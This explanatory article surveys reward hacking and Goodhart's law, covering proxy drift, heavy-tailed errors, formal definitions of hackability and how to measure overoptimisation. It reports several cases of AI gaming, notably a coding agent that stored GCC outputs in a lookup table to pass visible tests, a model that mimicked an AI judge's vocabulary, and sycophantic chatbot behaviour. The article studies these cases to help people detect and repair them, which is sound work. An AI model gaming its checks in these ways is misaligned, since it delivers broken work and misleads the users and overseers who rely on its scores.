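# Detecting and repairing drift, side effects and gaming in optimised metrics

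## What an optimised metric is and how it can fail

An optimised metric is a number that someone tries to raise because it stands in for something harder to measure. Schools try to raise examination scores as a stand-in for learning, and police forces the share of crimes they solve as a stand-in for good policing. Machine learning depends on such metrics throughout. User ratings commonly stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

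Each case has the same four parts. The *objective* is what people want, and it is usually difficult or impossible to measure directly. The *proxy metric* is the measurable quantity used in its place. The *optimiser* is whoever or whatever searches for higher values of the metric, such as a teacher, hospital or training algorithm. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the optimiser searches.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives every possible state *s* of a system a true value G(*s*) and a measured value M(*s*). A regulator who cannot observe G picks a threshold *c* and accepts only the states where M(*s*) ≥ *c*. A low threshold removes the plainly bad states. As *c* rises, fewer states pass, and the flaws in M have more influence on which ones do. In other settings, the pressure on a metric comes from the number of attempts, the length of training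 or the size of a bonus. A rough metric can therefore work well for years under light pressure and fail soon after someone attaches money to it.

### The machinery

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its outputs. Each output receives a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Over many repetitions, this can push the model strongly towards any output that scores well, including those that do so only because of a flaw in the scoring.

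No formula exists for a quality such as helpfulness, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human judgements. Lambert (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, train the reward model on those preferences, and then optimise the language model against it. In the standard form, the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The reward model therefore predicts a judgement that is itself only a stand-in for quality. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that give too much weight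 to supportive answers and too little to accurate ones can reinforce that behaviour.

Where a program can check the result, developers can replace the reward model with a *verifier*, the tests or program that decide whether a submission earns its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers are narrow, even though they look more solid than reward models. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same mark as a sound derivation.

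*Best-of-n selection* involves no training. Someone draws *n* answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Optimisation pressure increases with *n*, from none at *n* = 1 to a lot at *n* = 1,000.

### A running example

A user asks for a piece of software from a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises programs with little supervision. The agent receives a written specification and a suite of visible tests, and it revises its code until the tests pass. The objective is software that works in use, while the proxy metric is the share of visible tests that pass.

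Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks of this kind, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task also has a *held-out test* suite that the agent never sees. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already demands such combinations. Each task also comes with a *reference solution*, a known correct program, which passes both suites, so an honest and competent agent has nothing to fear from the hidden tests. The gap for a program *c* is simply

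Δ(*c*) = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The held-out suite is an *independent measure* here, meaning a second measurement of the objective that is not itself an optimisation target. It is a finite set of tests, so a gap of zero does not prove that a program is correct.

OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new program only recognised each test and printed the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it selected by visible score.

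The other program was a database. The agent wrote a separate piece of code for each type of query, and each piece passed its own test. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed after a join, so combined queries failed. This program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out tests.

### Five faults behind one symptom

A large gap shows that something is wrong but does not identify the fault. Several different faults produce a good score and a disappointed user, and they need different remedies.

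The metric may have been poor from the start. For example, if a visible test suite checked only whether the program starts without crashing, its score would reveal almost nothing about quality, even if nobody had ever tried to raise it. Wang and colleagues call this reward misspecification: the proxy fails to rank outputs in the order that the objective would. One way to look for it is to score programs whose authors never saw the tests. The database suite has some of this fault, since it would give full marks to disconnected pieces of code whoever wrote them. Optimising the metric less strongly does not help much here, because the score never contained enough information about quality.

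*Random noise* tends to inflate the top scores. Suppose that a few tests depend on timing and pass or fail by luck. Luck can raise or lower the score of one program scored once, but under best-of-n selection it mostly raises the winning score, because the top scorer tends to be both good and lucky. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the metric equals the true value plus normally distributed noise. If quality is also normally distributed, and quality and noise are independent with equal spread, a program that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average. They regard this shrinkage as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly harmless, because in this model a higher score still indicates a better program on average, and running the tests again exposes the luck.

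In *proxy drift*, the link between metric and objective weakens or reverses under optimisation pressure. The two compilers show a reversal, since the table had a higher visible score than the genuine compiler (97% against 53%) but a lower held-out score (zero against 43%). More generally, Zhao and colleagues found that extra search did not reliably close the gap, and that the worst cases often got worse as the search went on. The term "drift" does not specify a cause, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can produce it.

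*Gaming* means raising the metric by a route that does not advance the objective. The route is a *gaming channel*, and a specific use of it is an *exploit*. For the compiler, the channel was a fixed set of visible tests whose correct outputs anyone could get from GCC, and the exploit was the lookup table. A channel can exist for years without anyone using it, so a healthy-looking score is weak evidence that there is none. When an AI system games the score on which developers train or test it, this is usually called *reward hacking*, though writers define the term differently. Wang and colleagues reserve it for cases where optimisation raises the proxy and makes the true objective worse. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap, which includes the database, the lookup table and programs that simply miss difficult edge cases. Rates of "reward hacking" from different studies are therefore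 often not comparable.

Finally, pursuing a metric can cause *side effects*, which are changes, usually harmful, to things the metric does not count. Suppose the agent delivers an excellent compiler that passes every visible and held-out test, but deletes another team's files to make room for it. The metric and the objective have both gone up, yet the agent has done damage that more held-out tests of the compiler would never find. What counts as a side effect depends partly on how the user words the objective. A user who had asked for "a working compiler, with everything else left alone" would have included the files in the objective, but in practice nobody lists everything they would mind losing.

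These faults can occur alone, as when a test is unreliable and nobody exploits it, but they often occur together. The lookup table exploited a suite whose coverage was already thin, and it reversed the relation between the scores. The database case also involved thin coverage, but no comparable exploit.

### Gaming without intent

A metric can be gamed without any plan to deceive, although words like "gaming" and "cheating" suggest one. Any process that favours high scores will favour an exploit once it finds one, much as selection by visible score favoured the table. Rogero recounts an early case in which a simulated boat circled endlessly to collect power-ups and never finished its race. Simple algorithms of that period found such behaviour "more or less by accident", and training then reinforced it because it scored well.

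Rogero also describes two odder cases. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but it happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of the outputs to train further models, and by 2026 several versions mentioned goblins excessively. In the other case, researchers used labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, to train a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, the model learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan instead, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

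The same holds for much of the coding evidence. Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare, while failures to make features work together were much more common. Some recent models write out plans to fool a grader, which matters for predicting what else they might do. But whoever maintains the tests can find and close a channel without first determining the agent's intent.

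### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement of the problem, began in a dispute about money. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank cited it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but it held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that critics blamed lax policy, whereas he put much of the breakdown down to the change of regime, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.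 This looks like proxy drift with little or no gaming, since the banks were competing for business and had no score to inflate.

Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper the following year, lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The original claim was that any regular pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it as a means of control. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, the remark rested on limited empirical observation, without deeper analysis. The account adds that an authority that has set a target often wants to show success, and may ignore others' manipulation of the figures.

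The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view independently (Manheim, 2018, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*). He argued in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". His police example shows both effects. Forces under pressure to solve more crimes did not record some complaints, which is gaming. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which is a side effect on justice. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

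The popular slogan, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examinations in 1997. The slogan is much stronger than either original. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships, and Campbell described a risk that grows with use. Campbell also thought that achievement tests could remain valuable where teachers aimed at general competence, and that some official statistics, such as the US cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of distortion. The slogan implies that every target is already a bad measure, which leaves nothing to investigate, whereas the originals leave open how far a particular metric can be optimised before it fails.

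### Finding a fault and fixing it

Campbell also described an American experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific test questions. Almost everyone agreed that this was scandalous, but years later there was still no agreed rule on whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

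The visible tests in the SpecBench tasks check features singly, so Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine them and kept the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked the signal, and can widen the gap where the combinations are hard to implement. Extra visible tests would also not necessarily stop an agent from using the lookup table, since an agent that ran the old tests through GCC can do the same with the new ones.

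A *verified repair* is a change to a metric that someone has shown to reject the known exploit and still accept correct work. For the compiler, the lookup table must now fail and the reference solution must still pass. Both checks are needed because a verifier that rejected every submission would also reject the exploit. Often the person or system that finds the fault cannot change the metric because the tests belong to somebody else. The remaining option is *escalation*, which means reporting the suspected fault to someone with the authority to stop, change or overrule the metric.

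## Why a metric separates from its objective under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms of proxy drift: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate together, but each should produce distinct evidence.

### Regressional: the top scorers were partly lucky

With random noise, the metric is M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is noise unrelated to it. Suppose that G follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that X is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected true value behind a score of *m* is then

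E[G | M = *m*] = *m* / (1 + σ²).

If the noise variance is 1, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, so the metric overstates quality by 2 points. If a better test cuts the noise variance to 0.25, the same score implies 4 / 1.25 = 3.2, and the overstatement falls to 0.8. Each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected quality in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so the highest scorer remains the best choice.

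In the coding example, unreliable tests produce a winning score that drops on a rerun, by an amount you can estimate from how much scores vary between runs. Held-out scores should still rise with visible scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats this as the easiest of the four mechanisms to correct, since a formula like the one above gives the necessary discount. But rerunning helps only with luck that changes from run to run. If the suite always misses a certain bug, the error returns every time, and only different tests will reveal it.

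A weak correlation between metric and true value among the top scorers is poor evidence of drift. When quality and error have equal spreads, the correlation is 0.71 across all programs but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, even though those top scorers are on average 1.9 standard deviations better than the population. The correlation falls because their scores are similar, so error accounts for most of the remaining differences between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign": as the pass mark rises, the correlation shrinks towards zero while the objective keeps improving. They prove it for normal errors, including errors that are correlated with quality, provided that quality varies more than the error does. A better check for drift is whether the top scorers' average quality has stopped rising as the pass mark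 rises.

### Extremal: the old relationship runs out

Selection can also push a system into a region where the relationship between metric and objective no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The metric may rest on a simplification that was accurate over the observed range but omits terms that matter beyond it, or the world may behave differently outside that range. For example, a wind gauge can be accurate up to its design limit but read too low above it, and no amount of data from calm days would reveal the error.

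A reader's comment on *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay on modelling this problem, gives a small example with no noise and no cheating. The objective is *x* + *y*, but only *x* is measurable, and limited resources keep *x*² + *y*² at or below 2. Starting from zero, anyone can raise *x* without giving up any *y*, and the objective improves. The best point is *x* = *y* = 1, where the objective is 2. Raising *x* further, to its maximum of 1.41, forces *y* down to zero, and the objective falls to 1.41.

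The essay's example is a nail factory that managers judge by the number of nails. That metric is good for deciding how many machines to run, because machines affect only the number, but bad for choosing the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails but worse ones. The essay suggests that organisations often run into this problem because they have usually already made the improvements that involve no trade-off, so pushing one measure further makes another worse.

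The database from the coding example is a plausible case. A programmer who gets selecting, joining and grouping to work usually builds them on a shared design, so passing the separate tests would normally suggest that combined queries work too. The agent's search found an unusual program in which each operation worked only on its own. If the mechanism is extremal, visible and held-out scores should rise together over the ordinary range and diverge beyond it, and reruns should not change this pattern. Scoring ordinary databases on both suites would help show whether this happened or the visible suite was poor from the start.

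### Causal: acting on the metric breaks the link

Suppose the user deletes every visible test that the program fails. The pass rate rises to 100%, but the software is unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher altering grades. It is the simplest kind of causal failure, in which the regulator's intervention destroys the relationship that made the metric informative. In subtler kinds, the intervention changes a cause of the metric. For example, if a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, two tests that used to agree may agree less, because the teacher has changed one of the traits that made pupils do well on both.

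Reward models can go wrong in a similar way, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model can then learn to reward length, and a language model optimised against it will write longer answers that are no more informative.

In a causal failure, programs that reach a high score on their own are still good, but raising a program's score directly does not make it any better. More data of the same kind may not reveal this. In the reward-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, the researchers expected causal failures to look much like regressional ones. A more informative test is to apply the change to some programs chosen at random, leave the others alone, and see whether the held-out score moves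 with the visible one.

### Adversarial: someone else is optimising too

The fourth mechanism needs a second party, the agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the regulator offers a reward for the metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be fixed. The lookup-table compiler fits this model closely, with access to GCC as the overlooked cause.

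A gamed score depends on details of the metric that are irrelevant to the objective. Suppose a compiler is scored on a set of test programs. If the user replaces them with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, a genuine compiler should score about as well as before, but the score of a lookup table built from the original programs should collapse. Unlike random noise, gaming also adapts when the metric changes, because the agent looks for a way round the new rule.

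*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial failure out of its analysis because the models involved seemed too weak for it. The paper warned that its results might break down once models became capable enough. Coding agents now find exploits like the lookup table, so the warning applies to present systems.

An adversary can also use the other three mechanisms. The lookup table, for example, is extremal too, because no ordinary compiler resembles it. A single case may therefore deserve more than one label, and the labels are most useful for choosing the next check.

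### When large errors are common

The noise calculation was reassuring because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a well-known example of such a distribution.

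Suppose a program scores 20 in the model M = G + X, where M is the score, G is quality and X is noise. If quality and noise are both normal with equal spread, the most likely explanation is 10 of each, because two values of 10 are far more probable than one of 20 and one near 0. If the noise is heavy-tailed and quality is not, the most likely explanation is a single error of about 20, so the score is almost no guide to quality.

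Kwa and colleagues prove a precise version. They assume that quality and error are independent, that quality has a finite average, and that error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of quality. As the pass mark rises without limit, the expected quality of whatever passes then approaches the population average. Selection ends up doing no better than a random pick, which is what "catastrophic" means here. If the errors are still independent but have tails that shrink faster than any exponential, as normal errors do, expected quality instead grows without limit, as long as quality itself has no ceiling.

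Selecting hard on a metric can backfire even when the metric correlates almost perfectly with quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) took quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added heavy-tailed power-law noise with a spread only 1/256 as large. The overall correlation between metric and quality was above 0.9999. As selection tightened, expected quality first rose, then fell sharply, and finally returned to 0.5, its level with no selection. From this kind of case, they derive a rough warning that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds don't apply to every distribution. When quality also followed a power law, in an example with the same relative spread, selection became harmful only at about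 the top one in four million.

Heavy-tailed errors may arise where a system changes the people or things it acts on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to prefer what they have already seen, and used a metric that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric correlated at 0.8 with the objective. The algorithm with the highest metric scored 986 on the objective, while the best algorithm scored 56,539. They present this as only suggestive because the model is very simple.

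Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, measuring the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards, this distance can be almost zero while the average reward is arbitrarily high. The model can achieve this by very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. A score of one million, once in ten thousand answers, adds 100 to the average and barely changes the model's usual behaviour. They prove that such a model exists, but not that training would find it.

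Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. One model's scores on random text were roughly normally distributed. The other's were ambiguous on random text but roughly normal on 16,000 passages from a language model. A direct search for high-scoring text also found no scores extreme enough for a policy to exploit. These results suggest light tails, but they cover only two fairly small models and a small part of all possible text.

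In experiments with reward models, true quality eventually fell as optimisation continued, although optimisation should never be harmful when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. They describe a metric that is exactly right except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Although this noise averages zero and has light tails, almost all the very highest scores go to outputs in that middle band, so expected quality stops growing.

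Dependence between the error and the objective can also make lighter-tailed errors more harmful, contrary to the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the largest errors tend to occur on poor outputs. Optimising the metric then drives the objective towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Anyone assessing a metric therefore needs to know which outputs it overrates as well as how large its errors can get.

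### Three definitions of failure

Researchers have tried to define metric failure in a way that anyone could check, but three of their definitions disagree about ordinary cases. All three compare a policy's expected true reward with its expected proxy reward, where a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite orders. For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic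 alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Its main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them is constant over the set. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so every reward function that isn't constant has a direction in which it increases fastest. If two such directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other, and an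 open set includes policies that make that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves their main theorem another way and adds a condition missing from the finite result, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The finite result shows only that such a proxy exists, so the one already in use may still be hackable.

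Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts even policies that optimisation would hardly ever find, such as one where a dishwashing robot scores badly on the proxy but happens to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers, in practice, pick a metric that correlates with good results under some ordinary behaviour they have in mind. It therefore calls a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under that behaviour, which it calls the *reference policy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

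Their traffic simulation has self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. When the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. This failure couldn't be predicted from the correlation under normal driving, since human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The same pattern appeared in their other four settings, including one with a language model. Several of the five were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results don't show how often it happens in general.

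How we judge the lookup table depends on the reference policy. If the reference is the genuine compiler, the table is clearly hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Compared with having no compiler, the lookup table is useless but not harmful, unless someone relies on it.

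*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a *signed gap*, the expected proxy reward minus the expected true reward. In the coding example, the difference between visible and held-out pass rates is one such gap, with the held-out suite standing in for the true reward. The gap is easy to calculate, but it makes sense only when both rewards share a scale, and adding a constant to the proxy changes it. Wahi therefore advises researchers to report both rewards separately, and suggests also comparing the gap with its value before optimisation.

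The definitions differ most when a score rises and nothing else changes. Wahi describes a revision to a model's instructions that led the model to copy the vocabulary of the AI judge assessing it. The judge's approval of the model's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

| Case | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | Wahi's gap |
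|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table replaces genuine compiler | Hackable: the two scores rank the programs in opposite orders | Hacking, if the genuine compiler is the reference | Grows from 10 to 97 points |
| Score rises, quality unchanged | This pair does not show hackability | No hacking | Grows, if both share a scale |
| Every score is too high by the same amount | Unhackable | No hacking | Positive, but optimisation does not change it |

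### Must every imperfect metric fail?

People often cite Skalse and colleagues for a stronger claim than they proved. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) says they showed that a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, so exploits exist for "any non-trivial proxy". The original paper's abstract uses a similar shorthand, but the theorem exempts rewards that rank policies identically and requires a sufficiently rich set of policies.

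Wahi's counterexample uses the first exemption. Its proxy is the true reward plus a constant, as if a test suite gave every program ten extra marks. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct. Best-of-*n* selection therefore picks the same winner as it would with perfect scores, and more search cannot systematically make the result worse.

This refutes the universal claim but seldom applies to real metrics, whose errors are rarely so uniform. The normal-noise model is a more realistic exception. In it, the metric misranks many individual programs, but optimising it still improves the objective on average. Skalse and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of them.

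Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression. An evaluator reduces a rich objective to a simple score, so very different behaviours can get the same score, and optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Wahi agrees that compression creates the opportunities for reward hacking, but points out that a simple score can still preserve the ranking that matters for a particular task. Whether optimisation does harm depends on which of the score's errors it reaches.

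How far an optimiser moves from its starting point does not determine whether the gap between metric and objective grows. Wahi imagines three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The metric wrongly gives one point to the second, so the average score starts 0.33 too high. An optimiser that moves a long way, putting 70% of its probability on the first output and 15% on the second, shrinks the gap to 0.15. The gap grows to 0.40 if the optimiser makes only a small move, raising the second output's probability from 33% to 40%.

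A slightly larger example has five outputs and two faulty metrics. The first metric overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the second overrates a common, worthless one. Average true reward starts at 0.31. Under the first metric, best-of-*n* selection raises it to a peak of 0.68 at eight draws, but with more draws it falls towards 0.10 because the rare outputs are selected more often. Under the second, choosing the higher-scoring of just two draws cuts it to 0.18, so a limit of eight draws, which is best for the first metric, would be far too high for the second.

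## Finding the point at which a metric stops tracking its objective

To find how far a metric can safely be optimised, someone has to measure the objective separately as optimisation pressure increases. Proxy scores alone are not enough, because best-of-*n* raises them whether or not the objective improves.

### Measuring both curves

Suppose a team generates *n* programs, keeps the one with the best visible test score, and wants to know how large *n* should be.

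1. Choose an independent measure before starting, such as the held-out pass rate. Nobody may use it to select programs or train the agent, or it becomes a second proxy metric.
2. Choose several levels of optimisation pressure, beginning with none. For best-of-*n*, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 draws cover a wide range. In a training run, the levels can be saved versions of the model.
3. At each level, record both measures on the outputs that the optimiser selects at that level, using the same tasks throughout.
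4. Plot both averages against pressure and find where the independent measure is highest. The sign of trouble, in Wahi's formulation, is a step at which the proxy rises and the independently measured performance falls.
5. Estimate the uncertainty. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and find the peak again. Do this a couple of thousand times. If the peak lands anywhere from 16 to 1,024 draws, the data cannot locate it more closely than that.

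Picking the highest point of a noisy curve selects partly for favourable noise, so the chosen level will tend to look better than it is. Measuring that level again on fresh tasks corrects for this.

OpenAI describes a way to estimate the expected true quality of the best-of-*n* winner for every *n* up to *N* from a single batch of *N* outputs. The method ranks the outputs by proxy score, from 1 (worst) to *N* (best). The output ranked *i* has the highest proxy score in a share C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*N*, *n*) of all possible groups of *n* outputs, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Multiplying each output's true quality by its share and adding the results gives the estimate for that *n*.

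For example, suppose four outputs, from lowest to highest proxy score, have true qualities 1, 3, 4 and 2. For *n* = 2 the shares are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the expected quality is 17/6, or about 2.83. The same calculation gives 2.5 for one or three draws and 2 for four. The estimated peak is therefore at two draws, although four outputs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### An experiment with an artificial objective

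Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve in detail is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined the objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

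They measured pressure by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The KL divergence between the optimised model π and the original π₀ is the average, over answers *y* drawn from π, of log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)). It is zero when the two models behave identically. If someone keeps only answers from a set that the original model produces 1% of the time, it is log 100, or about 4.6. (The logarithms are natural, and the unit is the *nat*.) Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gold score:

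- best-of-*n*: gold = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The gold score starts at zero. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation pressure. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be correct at the very start, because its slope there is infinite.

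Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a limit found with one method does not carry over to the other. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, despite the difference in size.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is therefore fallible too, and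 the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

### A best-of-*n* calculation

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence depends only on the number of draws, provided that no two answers tie:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the gold score is *d*(1 − 0.25*d*). Its slope is 1 − 0.5*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 2, so the score peaks at a KL divergence of 4. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 4 gives about 147 draws.

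| Draws | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Anything from about 68 to 343 draws comes within 1% of the best score, so the exact peak is hard to find by experiment and hardly matters. Using 64 draws takes less than half as much computing as 147 and scores almost as well.

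The flat top also makes the start of a decline hard to detect. Between 147 and 1,000 draws, the gold score falls by only 0.046. If the difference between the two settings has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the team needs about 460 prompts for the fall to be twice its standard error. With 50 prompts, the team could easily miss the fall and might conclude that 1,000 draws is safe.

### What later experiments change

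The 2022 experiments did not find a clean rule for how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which answers have normally distributed quality. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ the spread of true quality and *p* the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt, then the gain in true quality is at most

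σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data raises the useful *K* by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-*n* means roughly ten times as many draws. The bound explains why gains stop, but does not show that they must reverse.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 draws and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the height of the peak closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Plain log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the rule about where to stop only indirectly.

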